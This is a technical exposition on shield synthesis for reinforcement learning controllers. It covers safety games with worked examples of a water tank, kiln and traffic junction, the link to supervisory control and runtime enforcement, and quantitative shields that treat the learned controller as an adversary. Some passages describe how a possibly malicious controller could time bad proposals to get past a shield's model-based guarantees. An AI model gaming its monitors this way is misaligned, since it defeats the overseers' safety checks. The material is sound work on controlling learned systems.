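Here *a*′ is a replacement for which δ(*g*, *l*, *a*′) is in W. Any safe action can be the replacement, but the construction fixes the choice in advance. The post-shield then updates its game state with the action it passed to the plant. If it used the proposed action instead, its game state would wrongly record an open valve after the shield had changed "open" to "close".

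The tank has only two actions, so if the shield blocks one, only the other can replace it. With more actions, the choice of replacement can affect performance considerably. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents TempestPy, a Python library that lets the user make this choice. A simple option is a fixed action such as braking, if it is safe in the current state. Another is the action with the lowest risk. A third option uses the *Q-value*, the learning algorithm's estimate of the return after an action. Choosing the safe action with the highest Q-value is meant to disturb the learned policy as little as possible.

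If the controller submits a ranking (*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ), the post-shield applies the same test to each entry in order and sends the first one that leads to a state in W. It uses its own replacement only if no entry does. For example, if a drone submits "north, east, south" and north and east could lead to a collision but south could not, the shield sends "south" to the plant. A list with one entry gives the ordinary post-shield. If the list contains every available action, the shield always sends the safe action that the controller ranked highest, which is the same action the controller would pick from a pre-shield's list.

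Both kinds of shield do little work at run time. TempestPy, for instance, performs the computationally demanding analysis once before training and stores the results. The user supplies a function that translates each observation into a state of the abstract model, and the shield looks up the actions for that state. The lookup depends on knowing the state, and Ehlers notes that the basic construction requires perfect sensing. If the tank held 96 litres but the sensor read 92, the shield would wrongly allow the valve to open.

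### Why a shielded plant stays safe

A shield is correct if it can always offer an action and no run that uses it violates the specification. Alshiekh and colleagues prove both properties by following the game step by step.

If the game starts outside the winning region, the algorithm reports that no shield exists. This would happen if the tank's users could draw 2 litres per second while only 1 litre flowed in. The level could then fall even with the valve open, so the algorithm would remove levels from the bottom up until none remained.

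When the play is in a state in W, by the definition of W there is, for every label the plant can produce, an action that leads to a state in W. The pre-shield's list is therefore never empty, and a post-shield always has a replacement. Because the shield allows only actions that lead to a state in W, the next state is also in W, and by the same reasoning the play stays in W forever.

The error state is not in W, so the play never reaches it. The specification could fail only after the plant deviated from the abstraction, and a plant that the abstraction covers never does. This holds for any choice of safe action at each step, regardless of how the controller chooses or whether it is still learning.

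### Why it blocks no more than necessary

Minimum interference must be proved separately. Alshiekh and colleagues show that, for every action the shield blocks, there is a plant on which allowing that action could lead to harm.

If the shield blocks an action after some history of labels and actions, that action would have led out of W, to a state from which the environment player can force a violation whatever the system player does. The environment player can do so using only labels that the abstraction permits, and the violation comes after finitely many steps because the specification is a safety property.

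The proof then constructs an MDP in which each label is drawn uniformly at random from those that the abstraction permits after the last action. Every finite sequence of permitted labels therefore has positive probability, including the sequence that the environment player would use. If the controller took the blocked action, a violation would have positive probability, whatever the controller did afterwards. The history so far is also possible in this MDP, so the shield's observations cannot rule out that this MDP is the actual plant.

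In the tank example, suppose the valve has been open for a long time, the level is between 3 and 4 litres, and the controller tries to close the valve. The valve must then stay closed for three steps, and in each step the abstraction allows the reading to stay the same or drop by 1. These outcomes are equally likely in the invented plant, so the reading goes from 3 to 0 with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.

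A real tank may be much less erratic. If nobody draws hot water at night, closing the valve at 3.5 litres would be harmless, but the shield still blocks it because the abstraction does not include the time of day. "Minimally interfering" means no other shield could permit more and still be safe on *every* plant the abstraction covers. A more precise abstraction can give a more permissive shield.

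### How long the computation takes

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the running time as linear in the size of the game graph, and *Towards Responsible AI* gives it as proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. A fast method starts at the error state and follows the arrows backwards. When the program finds a losing state, it crosses off the actions that could lead to it. A state with no actions left is also losing, and the program continues from there. This method needs to process each arrow only once. Checking every state again in each round would be slower, because a round may remove only a single state. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second on a desktop computer.

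Ehlers observes that computing a shield is in general as hard as computing a controller, because a shield is a controller that enforces a specification. Leaving the optimisation to the learning algorithm reduces the work. For example, the tank's game needs no model of the heater, while a synthesised controller that also minimised energy use would need one.

The size of the game depends heavily on how much the specification has to remember. Cano and colleagues study limits on speed, acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving fast, so its position alone does not determine whether it is in danger. If a model contains only positions, the shield has to work out the other quantities from the recent past. With steps of one second and positions *s*, these are

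speed = *s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋₁,
acceleration = *s*ₜ − 2*s*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ₋₂.

A limit on acceleration involves three successive positions, and a limit on jerk involves four. The direct way to handle such limits is to make each state of the game a window of successive positions. The ordinary fixpoint algorithm then applies. For a road with 100 positions and a limit on acceleration, this gives 100³, or one million, states.

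Cano and colleagues show that the shield only needs to store one position fewer than the window contains, because the possible next positions complete the window when the shield checks an action. This reduces the million windows to 100² = 10,000 pairs, and they prove that in general no shorter history is enough. If a specification limits both speed and acceleration, their algorithm can also solve for the speed limit alone first. A history that is losing under the speed limit is still losing when an acceleration limit is added, so the algorithm discards it before checking acceleration.

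## Is a shield a discrete-event supervisor?

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* places shielding within the general framework of supervisory control theory, with the shield as a high-level controller that may disable certain actions of a lower-level, learned controller. *Follow the STARs* (2025), a paper on shields for learned policies, also traces shielding partly to the formal supervision of control software and the monitoring of running programs. But the two are arguably distinct, because shielding adds a third component, a learned controller that might propose any action.

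Shields and discrete-event supervisors differ, but not because a shield also has to deal with a learned controller, at least when the requirement is pure safety. In that case, the plant and the learned controller can be treated as a single supervised system.

### Treating the learned controller as part of the plant

Supervisory control often deals with plants made of several parts. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025), for example, models a large plant as a collection of automata. Another automaton can represent the learned controller. It has a single state and allows every action at every turn, because the controller's behavior is unknown. Below, *supervised system* refers to the plant combined with this automaton, and "plant" keeps its usual meaning. The other terms translate as follows.

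| Supervisory control | Shielding |
|---|---|
| supervised system | plant and learned controller together |
| controllable event | action of the learned controller |
| uncontrollable event | response of the plant |
| history of events | labels and actions so far |
| enabled controllable events | the pre-shield's list |
| unmodelled choice among enabled events | the learned policy |

The word "controllable" can mislead here, because it means only that the shield can block the event. The learned controller's actions are controllable even though nobody has verified the controller. The wind is uncontrollable even if meteorologists understand it perfectly. A command that a human operator sends straight to the plant, bypassing the shield, would also be uncontrollable.

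Earlier work covered parts of this translation. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022), which claims to be the first paper to connect the two fields, points out parallels between supervisors and MDP policies when all events are controllable. In *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023), a supervisor disables some of a learner's actions while it explores. That paper also assumes that the supervisor can disable any action, and leaves the full connection with supervisory control to future work.

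### A kiln with four readings

A small example shows how closely the two constructions agree. A learned controller runs a kiln whose thermometer has four readings: cool, warm, hot and overheated. At each step the controller chooses "heat" or "rest", and the thermometer then gives a new reading. The kiln must never overheat.

| Reading | Possible readings after "heat" | Possible readings after "rest" |
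|---|---|---|
| cool | cool, warm | cool |
| warm | warm, hot | cool, warm |
| hot | hot, overheated | warm, overheated |

The shield's algorithm first removes the overheated state. It then removes the hot state, where both actions can lead to overheating. The warm state stays because "rest" is safe there. The winning region is therefore cool and warm. The pre-shield allows both actions when the kiln is cool and only "rest" when it is warm.

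In the supervisory version, "heat" and "rest" are controllable events and the readings are uncontrollable. After each action, the automaton waits in an intermediate state for the next reading. The algorithm removes the two intermediate states that follow an action in the hot state, because the uncontrollable reading "overheated" can come next. Whether it also removes the hot state depends on which states the modeller has marked as completed tasks.

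If the modeller marks hot, the supervisor can let the kiln reach hot and disable both actions there. Ehlers and colleagues mention this reading of a marked state, in which the plant stops. The supervisor keeps the hot state, so it also allows "heat" at warm, which the shield forbids. This is safe in the model, but a real kiln doesn't hold its temperature while it waits for a command, and a shield has to send some action at every step.

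The mismatch disappears if the modeller marks only the intermediate states, in which the controller has just acted. Non-blocking then means another action must always be possible. The hot state has no permitted action, so the algorithm removes it. It then removes the intermediate state reached by choosing "heat" when the kiln is warm, because the kiln could become hot from there. The supervisor now enables exactly the actions on the pre-shield's list.

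The same argument works for any fully observed safety property when actions and responses alternate. A pre-shield is a safe supervisor that always enables at least one action, so the maximally permissive supervisor of this kind allows every action the pre-shield allows. Conversely, under such a supervisor the plant can reach only states from which the enabled actions keep it safe forever. These states are all in the winning region, and the pre-shield allows every action that is certain to stay in that region. The pre-shield and the maximally permissive supervisor therefore allow the same actions at every point the supervised system can reach.

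If the kiln starts at hot, neither construction has a solution. In such cases, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends lowering the safety requirement if possible.

### Where the match breaks down

A post-shield can replace an unsafe action, which a supervisor cannot do. When the controller proposes "heat" in a warm kiln, the post-shield sends "rest" instead. A supervisor could only disable "heat" and wait for the supervised system to produce another event. One can think of a post-shield as a supervisor combined with a selector that picks a safe action whenever the proposal is unsafe. The plant never does anything that a pre-shield would have ruled out, so substitution adds no safety beyond what the pre-shield's list of allowed actions provides.

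Substitution matters more when something has to happen. If a drone must eventually reach its destination and its controller never heads there, another component has to send the right action. Unlike a supervisor, which cannot send actions, a post-shield can do this, although any time it intervenes may be too early.

The basic shield also has no marked states. It must always leave the controller at least one action, but it can let the task become impossible to finish. A shield that only prevents collisions lets a drone circle until its battery is too low to reach its destination, as long as it can still land safely. A non-blocking supervisor with the destination as its marked state would forbid any detour that puts the destination out of reach.

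Shields can use this idea too. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that only keeps the controller out of states from which the goal is unreachable. Under certain assumptions, this ensures that the drone reaches the goal. One assumption is that the controller is *ε-greedy*, meaning that it usually takes the action it estimates to be best but takes a random one with a small probability ε. It then eventually tries every action that the shield allows. Non-blocking alone guarantees only that a route to the goal exists, and the random actions lead the drone to take it eventually.

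Shields and discrete-event supervisors also differ in timing. In the shield's game, the plant and the system player take turns, as in reactive synthesis, where Schmuck and colleagues describe the interaction as a sequence of computation cycles. In a discrete-event system, events can occur in any order the automaton allows. For example, a user can press the button on a coffee machine five times before the machine grinds once.

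To cover such behaviour, a shield's abstraction must combine everything that can happen between two commands into one response. If the kiln could rise by two readings between commands, the abstraction would have to include "hot" as a possible response to "heat" when the reading is "cool". The shield would then forbid heating altogether, so the kiln would stay cold.

Finally, supervisory control does not model how the supervised system chooses among the enabled events, whereas a learned controller chooses by expected return. The safety argument covers every possible choice, but performance depends on how the controller chooses, because the shield may block the action with the highest return. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* proves that, in its setting, a supervisor can restrict exploration effectively and still preserve optimality. Also, if the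 best rewards lie at the edge of the winning region, a learned controller will return there repeatedly and encounter an error in that part of the model sooner than a controller that chose at random.

### What "offline" means

Supervisors and most shields are both synthesized before the system runs and act while it runs, so calling supervisors offline and shields online is misleading. A supervisor responds to every event during operation. In the water tank example, the shield is computed in advance, and its run-time work is little more than a lookup. Alshiekh and colleagues define the shield as a finite reactive system with fixed transition and output functions, so it stays the same while the controller learns.

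The fields differ in how much they decide before the system runs. Reactive synthesis normally fixes every output for every history of inputs. Supervisory control fixes the set of enabled events for every history and leaves the supervised system to choose among them at run time. Shielding does the same, but the choice belongs to a policy that may change over time.

One exception is a shield that limits the probability of harm. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it may tighten its threshold when the controller starts to approach unsafe regions and relax it as the controller improves.

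### Shields as run-time enforcers

Shielding is also a form of *runtime enforcement*, in which a monitor corrects the behaviour of a running program. A *security automaton* stops the program before its first forbidden action. An *edit automaton* can also drop individual actions or insert new ones. *Comparing Controlled System Synthesis and Suppression Enforcement*, by Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, lists both shields and security automata as kinds of monitor.

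*Suppression monitors*, which can only drop actions, come closest to supervisors. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes them as particularly useful for safety properties, because they can drop an action as soon as it is clear that a violation is about to occur. In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), the monitor sits between a program and the system it uses, and accepts or rejects each action the program requests. Actions the monitor cannot control, such as the program's internal computations, correspond to uncontrollable events.

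Aceto and colleagues compare suppression with *controlled system synthesis*, which removes faulty behaviour from a system before deployment. They adapt their version from *Maximally Permissive Controlled System Synthesis for Non-Determinism and Modal Logic* (2017) by van Hulst, Reniers and Fokkink. *Maximally Permissive Controlled System Synthesis for Modal Logic* (2014), by the same three researchers, presents a method that incorporates most supervisory control concepts, including controllability and marked states. They checked the method's correctness with the proof assistant Coq.

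The comparison uses a server that accepts a request, answers it and writes a log entry. After a request, it can also shut down instead of answering. A faulty version sometimes answers the same request twice, and the requirement forbids two answers in a row. The two methods repair it in different ways:

- The suppression monitor lets the first answer through. If the server produces a second one, the monitor drops it and every visible action after it.
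- Controlled system synthesis deletes the step that produces the second answer. After one answer, the new server can only write its log entry and wait for the next request.

Aceto and colleagues prove that the two repaired servers can produce the same *traces*, or finite sequences of visible actions. The result holds for every safety property in the logic they use. Their proof translates the property's formula into a monitor piece by piece. The monitor suppresses an action where the formula makes it a violation and lets it pass elsewhere. Since systems with the same traces satisfy the same safety properties, Aceto and colleagues call controlled system synthesis the static counterpart of suppression.

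They also prove that the two methods are not fully equivalent. After its first answer, the monitored server may still try to answer again. The monitor suppresses that attempt and all later output, so the log entry never appears. The server from controlled system synthesis can always write its log entry. This difference does not show in the traces, because "request, answer" is the beginning of a correct run in both cases. In supervisory control terms, the monitored server has blocked. A post-shield avoids this kind of silence by sending a replacement.

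The comparison assumes that every action is controllable. Aceto and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, since enforcement models can easily be adapted to include uncontrollable actions. For shields, the assumption removes the hardest part of the problem. In Aceto and colleagues' theorem, one monitor per formula works for every system, so the monitor needs no model of the system it watches. It can wait until the last moment because it can always drop the action that would violate the formula. On the kiln, a rise in temperature causes the violation, and no monitor can drop that. The shield has to act two steps earlier, when the kiln is still warm, and it needs a model of the kiln to determine when to act.

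*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) instead distinguishes supervisory control, which changes a system's internal behaviour before deployment, from enforcement, which wraps a black box and acts as a proxy for its inputs and outputs. This account of supervisory control describes controlled system synthesis well, but it fits Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor less well, since their supervisor can remain a separate component that responds to each event. By the same criterion, a shield falls between the two fields because it treats the learned controller as a black box, like an enforcer, but needs a model of the plant, like a supervisor.

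### Analysing a design without running the shield

Offline synthesis also shows whether any safe strategy exists. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, use it mainly for this purpose. They solve a safety game for a computer network while it is still being designed, to find out whether a defender could protect it. If a defender could, the shield is evidence of this and does not have to be installed.

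The test network has five computers: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The attacker starts in the gateway and can spread along six one-way links or take compromised machines offline. The defender can check, isolate, reconnect or repair machines. The attacker and defender take turns. At least three machines must keep working, and the database and the backup server must never both be compromised or destroyed.

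A separate specification limits the attacker, here to at most two attempts to destroy a machine. The algorithm deletes attacker moves that exceed this limit. Hsain and Almuhammadi explain that it must not count these moves as safety violations instead, because the attacker could then win from anywhere by breaking its own limit, and no network would be defensible. Alshiekh and colleagues' paradise state solves the same problem in ordinary shields.

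The game has 150,000 positions, of which 100,000 already violate the requirement. The attacker can force a violation from another 26,270. The remaining 23,730 positions form the winning region. The network is defensible because this region includes the starting position.

Hsain and Almuhammadi then changed one thing at a time, and all four variants were also defensible. To compare the variants further, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other by reinforcement learning. Both had to stay inside the winning region, so every game met the safety requirement. The last column gives the average share of machines that were clean (connected, working and free of the attacker) over the final 200 training episodes.

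| Network | Positions in the winning region | Clean machines |
|---|---|---|
| original | 23,730 | 53.9% |
| 13 links instead of 6 | 23,310 | 22.7% |
| no limit on destroying machines | 20,526 | 47.5% |
| only two machines must keep working | 33,966 | 77.9% |
| one link removed | 23,858 | 80.7% |

The removed link is a forgotten remote-access connection that lets the attacker reach the workstation without going through the web server. Deleting it adds only 128 positions to the winning region but raises the share of clean machines by almost 27 percentage points. The 13-link network is also defensible, although the attacker keeps most of its machines from being clean.

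So every design in these experiments received the same verdict. Hsain and Almuhammadi also generated 90 random networks, and all of those were defensible too. The large differences come from the trained players and depend on choices such as the reward and the rule for starting a new attack. With an earlier reward, both players settled into doing nothing.

A negative verdict would be more conclusive. In a finite safety game, one of the two players has a winning strategy from each position, so a starting position outside the winning region proves that no defence exists within the model. Simulated attacks could not prove this, however many were run. The method currently requires a small, deterministic model that both players can observe completely. Each additional machine multiplies the number of positions by five, so a network of ten machines with the same two specifications would have about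 469 million positions.

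## How is a shield synthesised against an adversarial controller?

A safety game sorts actions into those that keep the plant safe and those that may not, but many faults of learned controllers don't fit this scheme. For example, it is reasonable and harmless for a traffic light controller to keep a farm road waiting a little longer because the highway is busy. If the controller does this at every step, the farm road never gets a green light, but a safety shield would not intervene because no single decision is unsafe.

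Avni, Bloem and colleagues synthesise shields for such faults by assigning costs to them in *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers Through Quantitative Games* (2019). As in safety shielding, the problem involves a plant, a controller and a shield, but they model the plant probabilistically and treat the controller as the adversary.

| Construction | Plant | Learned controller | What the algorithm produces |
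|---|---|---|---|
| classical synthesis | adversary | none | the whole controller |
| safety shield | adversary | may propose anything | safe actions for each state |
| quantitative shield | random, with given probabilities | adversary | one action for each state and proposal |

### Faults that a safety shield misses

Könighofer's slides for the talk *Shield Synthesis for AI* (2019) list three problems with a traffic-light controller that has learned to minimise total waiting time. Features such as bus priority are difficult to add. The controller performs badly in traffic that was not covered in training, such as rush hour after training on evenly spread traffic. It also does not account for local fairness, so the best result for the city may leave one farm road on red.

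Avni and colleagues use a shield that treats the controller as a black box and leaves it unchanged. They argue that the alternative, retraining the controller with a different reward, is expensive and can have unexpected side effects. They assume that the controller performs well on average but has no worst-case guarantee, so the shield should rarely intervene.

"Most of the time" needs a definition, though. A safety shield interferes minimally if it overrides only actions that could lead out of the winning region. Waiting times have no such boundary, because one more bad light phase rarely does serious damage. The shield therefore has to compare the penalty for overriding the controller with the penalty for letting it carry on.

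### The junction as a Markov decision process

The running example is a junction of four roads. The shield's model records the number of cars waiting in the north, east, south and west queues, counting each up to a cut-off *k*. With *k* = 5, the state (3, 5, 3, 1) means that three cars wait in the north, at least five in the east, three in the south and one in the west. The two actions are green for north–south (NS) and green for east–west (EW).

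If the action is NS, one car leaves each of the north and south queues, which turns (3, 5, 3, 1) into (2, 5, 2, 1). After the departures in each step, zero or one new car joins each queue, and all 16 combinations of arrivals are equally likely in the model. If new cars arrive from the north and the east, the next state is (3, 5, 2, 1), since the east queue is already at the cut-off.

At run time, the shield acts as a post-shield that summarises the plant as a list of queue lengths. The controller can use any information about the junction and its whole history.

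### Scoring behaviour and interference

The costs come from *weighted automata*. A weighted automaton reads a sequence of events, as a specification automaton does, but instead of having an error state it attaches a number to every transition. If an infinite run produces the costs c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, its value is the *long-run average*

lim (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n, as *n* goes to infinity.

If the average never settles, the definition uses its lower limit. Such objectives are called *mean-payoff* objectives. A long-run average does not depend on any finite stretch of the run, so a junction that stays jammed for the first three hours and then works perfectly has the same value as one that works perfectly from the start.

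One automaton produces the *behavioural score*, BEH, from the states and the actions that reach the plant. Avni and colleagues suggest several versions for the junction. The "max queue" score gives each step a penalty equal to the length of the longest queue. A fairness score uses the difference between the two directions, |(north + south) − (east + west)|. The state (3, 5, 3, 1) therefore has a penalty of 5 under the first score but 0 under the second, because six cars are waiting in each direction. An automaton with memory could also penalise lights that change too often.

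The plant has to be random here because, under the max queue score, an adversarial plant could give every shield the same behavioural score. It could send a car into every queue at every step, so that no queue would shrink and two would grow. The longest queue would then reach the cut-off and stay there whatever the lights did, and the best shield would be one that never intervenes.

The second automaton produces the *interference score*, INT, by comparing the action the controller proposes with the action the shield sends. In the simplest version, a step scores 1 if the shield overrides the controller and 0 otherwise, so the long-run average is the fraction of steps with an override. With a little memory, the automaton can assign 1 to the first override in a run and 2 to each override that immediately follows another. A shield that overrides three steps in every ten then averages 0.3 per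 step if the overrides are spread out, and 0.5 if they are consecutive. Lower scores are better, so this version favours short interventions.

Such a score only makes sense if the proposal and the final action are separate moves. In a pure safety problem, the learned controller can be treated as part of the plant without losing anything, as the comparison with supervisors showed. Here the score depends on whether the controller or the shield chose the action, so the model has to keep the two separate.

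### One weight for two scores

A shield that never intervenes has a perfect interference score, and one that takes over completely may have an excellent behavioural score. Avni and colleagues combine the two with a weight λ between 0 and 1. The value of a shield is the worst expected cost that any controller can cause:

val(shield) = sup E[λ · INT + (1 − λ) · BEH].

The supremum ranges over all controllers, and the expectation E averages over the random arrivals. An optimal shield minimises this value.

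A large λ makes overrides expensive. It suits a controller that the engineers trust, while a small λ suits a poor one. (The convention is not universal. Könighofer attaches λ to behaviour in her slides, so there a large λ makes the shield intervene *more*.)

Avni and colleagues give two technical reasons for minimising a weighted sum of the two scores instead of minimising each separately. They know of no general algorithm for games with chance moves and two such objectives, and even without chance moves an optimal strategy may need infinite memory. The weighted sum avoids both problems, but someone has to choose λ before the shield is synthesised, and it stays fixed afterwards. *Follow the STARs* allows a similar parameter to change during operation. Its shield combines the action probabilities of a learned policy with the obligation to reach certain states repeatedly. An operator can strengthen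 the obligation when, for example, a robot's battery is nearly empty and it must reach a charging station.

### A controller with one kind of mistake

To illustrate the formula, suppose the controller proposes either a good action or a bad one in every step. A bad action that reaches the plant has a behavioural cost of 1, and an override has an interference cost of 1. The effects don't last beyond the step.

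When the controller proposes a bad action, the shield can let it through for a weighted penalty of 1 − λ or override it for a penalty of λ. A good action incurs no penalty if the shield does not change it. The worst-case controller proposes a bad action at every step, so the lowest penalty per step that the shield can guarantee is the smaller of λ and 1 − λ.

With λ = 0.3, an override has a cost of 0.3 and a bad action has a cost of 0.7. The optimal shield overrides every bad action, so its worst-case cost is 0.3 per step. If the controller errs in only 10% of steps, the expected cost with the shield is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 per step, a tenth of the worst case. Without the shield, it is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 per step.

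With λ = 0.7 the figures swap. The penalty is 0.3 for letting a bad action through and 0.7 for overriding it, so the optimal shield never intervenes. The guarantee is again 0.3, but it would hold without the shield.

### The game between controller and shield

At a real junction, an action has lasting effects, because a car that doesn't leave now is still waiting at the next step. Avni and colleagues therefore model the problem as a two-player stochastic game. The controller (Player 1) tries to maximise the long-run average cost, while the shield (Player 2) tries to minimise it. "Nature" makes the random moves.

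A basic position of the game records the state of the plant model and the current states of the two weighted automata. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The controller proposes an action. The new position records the proposal.
2. The shield sends either this action or a different one. Both automata take a step, and the game charges λ times the interference cost plus 1 − λ times the behavioural cost.
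3. Nature picks the next state of the plant with the probabilities that the model gives for the action the shield sent.

If the fairness score has a cut-off of 6 and λ = 0.4, and the queues are (1, 5, 1, 3), then two cars are waiting north–south and eight east–west, a difference of 6. The controller selects NS. If the shield keeps NS, the penalty for the step is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. If the shield switches to EW, the penalty is 0.4 higher, because the behavioural part depends only on the queues at the start of the step.

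The benefit comes one step later. After NS the queues are (0, 5, 0, 3) before new cars arrive, a difference of 8. After EW they are (1, 4, 1, 2), a difference of 4. Arrivals are equally likely on all sides and cannot reverse the imbalance, so these are also the expected differences at the next step. An override charged at 0.4 therefore lowers the next expected charge by 0.6 × (8 − 4) = 2.4.

Once both players' strategies are fixed, only nature's moves remain, and the game becomes a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The strategies' expected cost per step is the average cost of the chain's states, weighted by the share of time the chain spends in each.

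Both players have optimal strategies that are *memoryless*, which means they depend only on the current position. Such a strategy for the shield is a table with one entry for each combination of plant state, automaton states and proposed action.

### Why one step is not enough

A smaller constructed junction shows how much the long-run answer can differ from a comparison of single steps. In this model, the farm road has room for one waiting car. A car arrives with probability 0.1 per step if there is room, and every step that begins with a car waiting has a behavioural cost of 1. The worst controller never gives the farm road a green light.

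If the shield never intervenes, a car eventually arrives and then waits forever. The long-run cost is 1 − λ per step. If the shield gives the farm road green whenever a car is waiting, that car leaves, and the next step begins with a new one only with probability 0.1. In the long run, 10% of steps begin with a waiting car, and those are the steps in which the shield overrides the controller. The cost is

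0.1 × λ + 0.1 × (1 − λ) = 0.1.

At λ = 0.7, an override has a cost of 0.7 and each step with a waiting car has a cost of 0.3. The optimal shield intervenes, even though the override has a higher cost than a single step of waiting, because the car would otherwise add 0.3 at every later step. Intervening reduces the long-run cost from 0.3 to 0.1.

Above λ = 0.9 the optimal shield leaves the car waiting forever, since this now costs less than 0.1 per step. A quantitative shield therefore guarantees that the farm road eventually gets green only if the weights assign a high enough cost to permanent neglect. The cut-off also matters, because the model treats fifty waiting cars the same as one, which artificially limits the cost of neglect. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in traffic simulations. When interference had a high cost,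 the shields started to intervene only after the cut-off had been raised several times, so that the model reflected the real queue lengths.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Avni and colleagues states that the game has optimal memoryless strategies, and that the shield built from such a strategy for Player 2 is optimal for the given plant model, scores and λ. If the game has value *v*, this shield keeps the expected long-run average of the weighted cost in the model at or below *v* for every controller that chooses its proposals from the history of queue lengths. No other shield can guarantee a smaller bound, even with unlimited memory.

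The controller can be badly trained or even malicious. Its goals are usually close to the shield's, so it is debatable whether preparing for these cases makes sense.

The guarantee covers only the weighted sum. Since neither cost is negative in these examples, it also implies that INT is at most *v*/λ and BEH at most *v*/(1 − λ). For the farm road with λ = 0.7 and *v* = 0.1, the shield therefore overrides at most about 14% of steps, and a car waits in at most a third of them. The true figure against the worst controller is 10% for both. In the example with good and bad actions and λ = 0.3, the limit on interference is 0.3/0.3 = 1, which does not restrict it.

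A safety property can also be written as a cost, using an automaton that moves to an error state after the first violation and assigns a cost of 1 at every step from then on. The resulting shield is weaker than a safety shield because it can allow a violation to reduce interference, which a safety shield never does. If preventing the violation takes an override at every step, the cost per step is λ for prevention and 1 − λ for the violation, so the optimal shield allows the violation when λ is above 0.5.

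Finally, the theorem covers only the model of the plant. Avni and colleagues make no assumption about how closely the model matches the real plant, and they point out that the guaranteed scores therefore imply nothing about performance on it. For instance, a controller that sees cars approaching can predict arrivals that the model treats as random, and could time its bad proposals accordingly.

### Solving the game

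Stochastic mean-payoff games are much harder to solve than safety games. The problem of deciding whether the shield can keep the cost below a given limit is in both NP and coNP, so either answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. Such problems are unlikely to be among the hardest in NP, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for this one.

Avni and colleagues used *strategy iteration*, which starts from some strategy and improves it until no improvement is possible. Each round takes polynomial time. The number of rounds can be exponential in the worst case but is usually small in practice. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) partly explains this by proving that a variant of strategy iteration takes polynomial time on average when small random changes are applied to the input. The proof covers games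 without chance moves, so it doesn't apply directly to a shield for random traffic.

In 2019 the best known algorithms for the full problem took exponential time. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives a quasipolynomial method, meaning that its running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential function. The method solves a related class of stochastic games, and known reductions extend the result to stochastic mean-payoff games. It treats the values of all positions as the coordinates of one unknown point, starts with a box that contains this point, and repeatedly cuts an eighth off every side while keeping the point inside. Soleymani and Farina note that OpenAI released preprints at the same time with quasipolynomial algorithms for several kinds of mean-payoff game, including the stochastic kind.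 Because these advances concern the worst case, they have not yet made shields faster to compute.

For the junction, the practical obstacle is the number of positions, which grows with the fourth power of the cut-off. Avni and colleagues give a synthesis time "in the order of minutes" at *k* = 6. Pranger and colleagues later timed the same implementation and got lower figures at first, followed by a steep rise:

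| Cut-off *k* | Synthesis time |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 seconds |
| 5 | 4.7 seconds |
| 6 | 14.3 seconds |
| 7 | 85 seconds |
| 8 | 377 seconds |
| 9 | 632 seconds |
| 10 | over the limit of 900 seconds |

Between *k* = 6 and *k* = 9 the game grows only four- or fivefold, but the time grows by a factor of 44.

Much of this was due to the implementation. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) presents a synthesis tool that solves the same kind of game by *value iteration*, which repeatedly updates an estimate for each position from the estimates for its successors. It was orders of magnitude faster on the traffic example. The paper also applies the tool to a warehouse robot whose corridor may be blocked. The shield penalises waiting and forces the robot to take a detour once the penalty becomes too high. The largest of these games had 186,624 states.

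### Traffic lights in simulation

Avni and colleagues tested their shields in SUMO, an open traffic simulator, with randomly generated traffic. The learned controller was a neural network that set the lights for a whole road network, which had two junctions in most experiments. For each junction it received the number of cars approaching from each direction and their accumulated waiting times, eight values in all. It chose among four combinations of lights. Training used Q-learning and ran for 100 rounds of 1,500 simulated seconds, each followed by 2,000 seconds without new cars. This took about an hour and a half in total.

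The program synthesised a local shield for one junction and placed a copy at each of the others. In most experiments the shield used the fairness score, a penalty of 1 per override and *k* = 6. The shield's table had 2,592 entries, which corresponds to six possible lengths for each queue and two actions. It took up about 60 kilobytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the controller.

The experiments all compared the total waiting time of all cars under the same controller with and without a shield. The shield does not minimise total waiting time, so the theorem does not apply to these results. Any improvement is empirical evidence that queue balance is a useful proxy for waiting time.

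In the first experiment, the traffic resembled the training traffic and only λ varied. For most values the shield intervened in well under 10% of steps. At small values it intervened more often and waiting times got worse, because a simple table of queue lengths handles ordinary traffic much less well than a trained controller does. Around λ = 0.4 the shield reduced waiting times, which surprised Avni and colleagues. From about λ = 0.5 it never intervened.

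That last threshold is lower than the definitions suggest. In the state (1, 5, 1, 3), an override is still worthwhile at λ = 0.6, since it adds a cost of 0.6 and lowers the next expected charge by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Perhaps the trained controller rarely made such mistakes, or perhaps the implementation scaled the two costs differently. Either way, a value of λ that works in one set-up is little help in choosing one for the next, and Avni and colleagues report that the threshold changed between experiments.

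The gains were larger in rush-hour traffic, with many more cars on the north–south route than in training. Here the shield assigned a higher cost to cars waiting in the north and south queues, and waiting times fell for most values of λ below 0.7. Changing the costs worked better than raising the arrival probabilities in the model.

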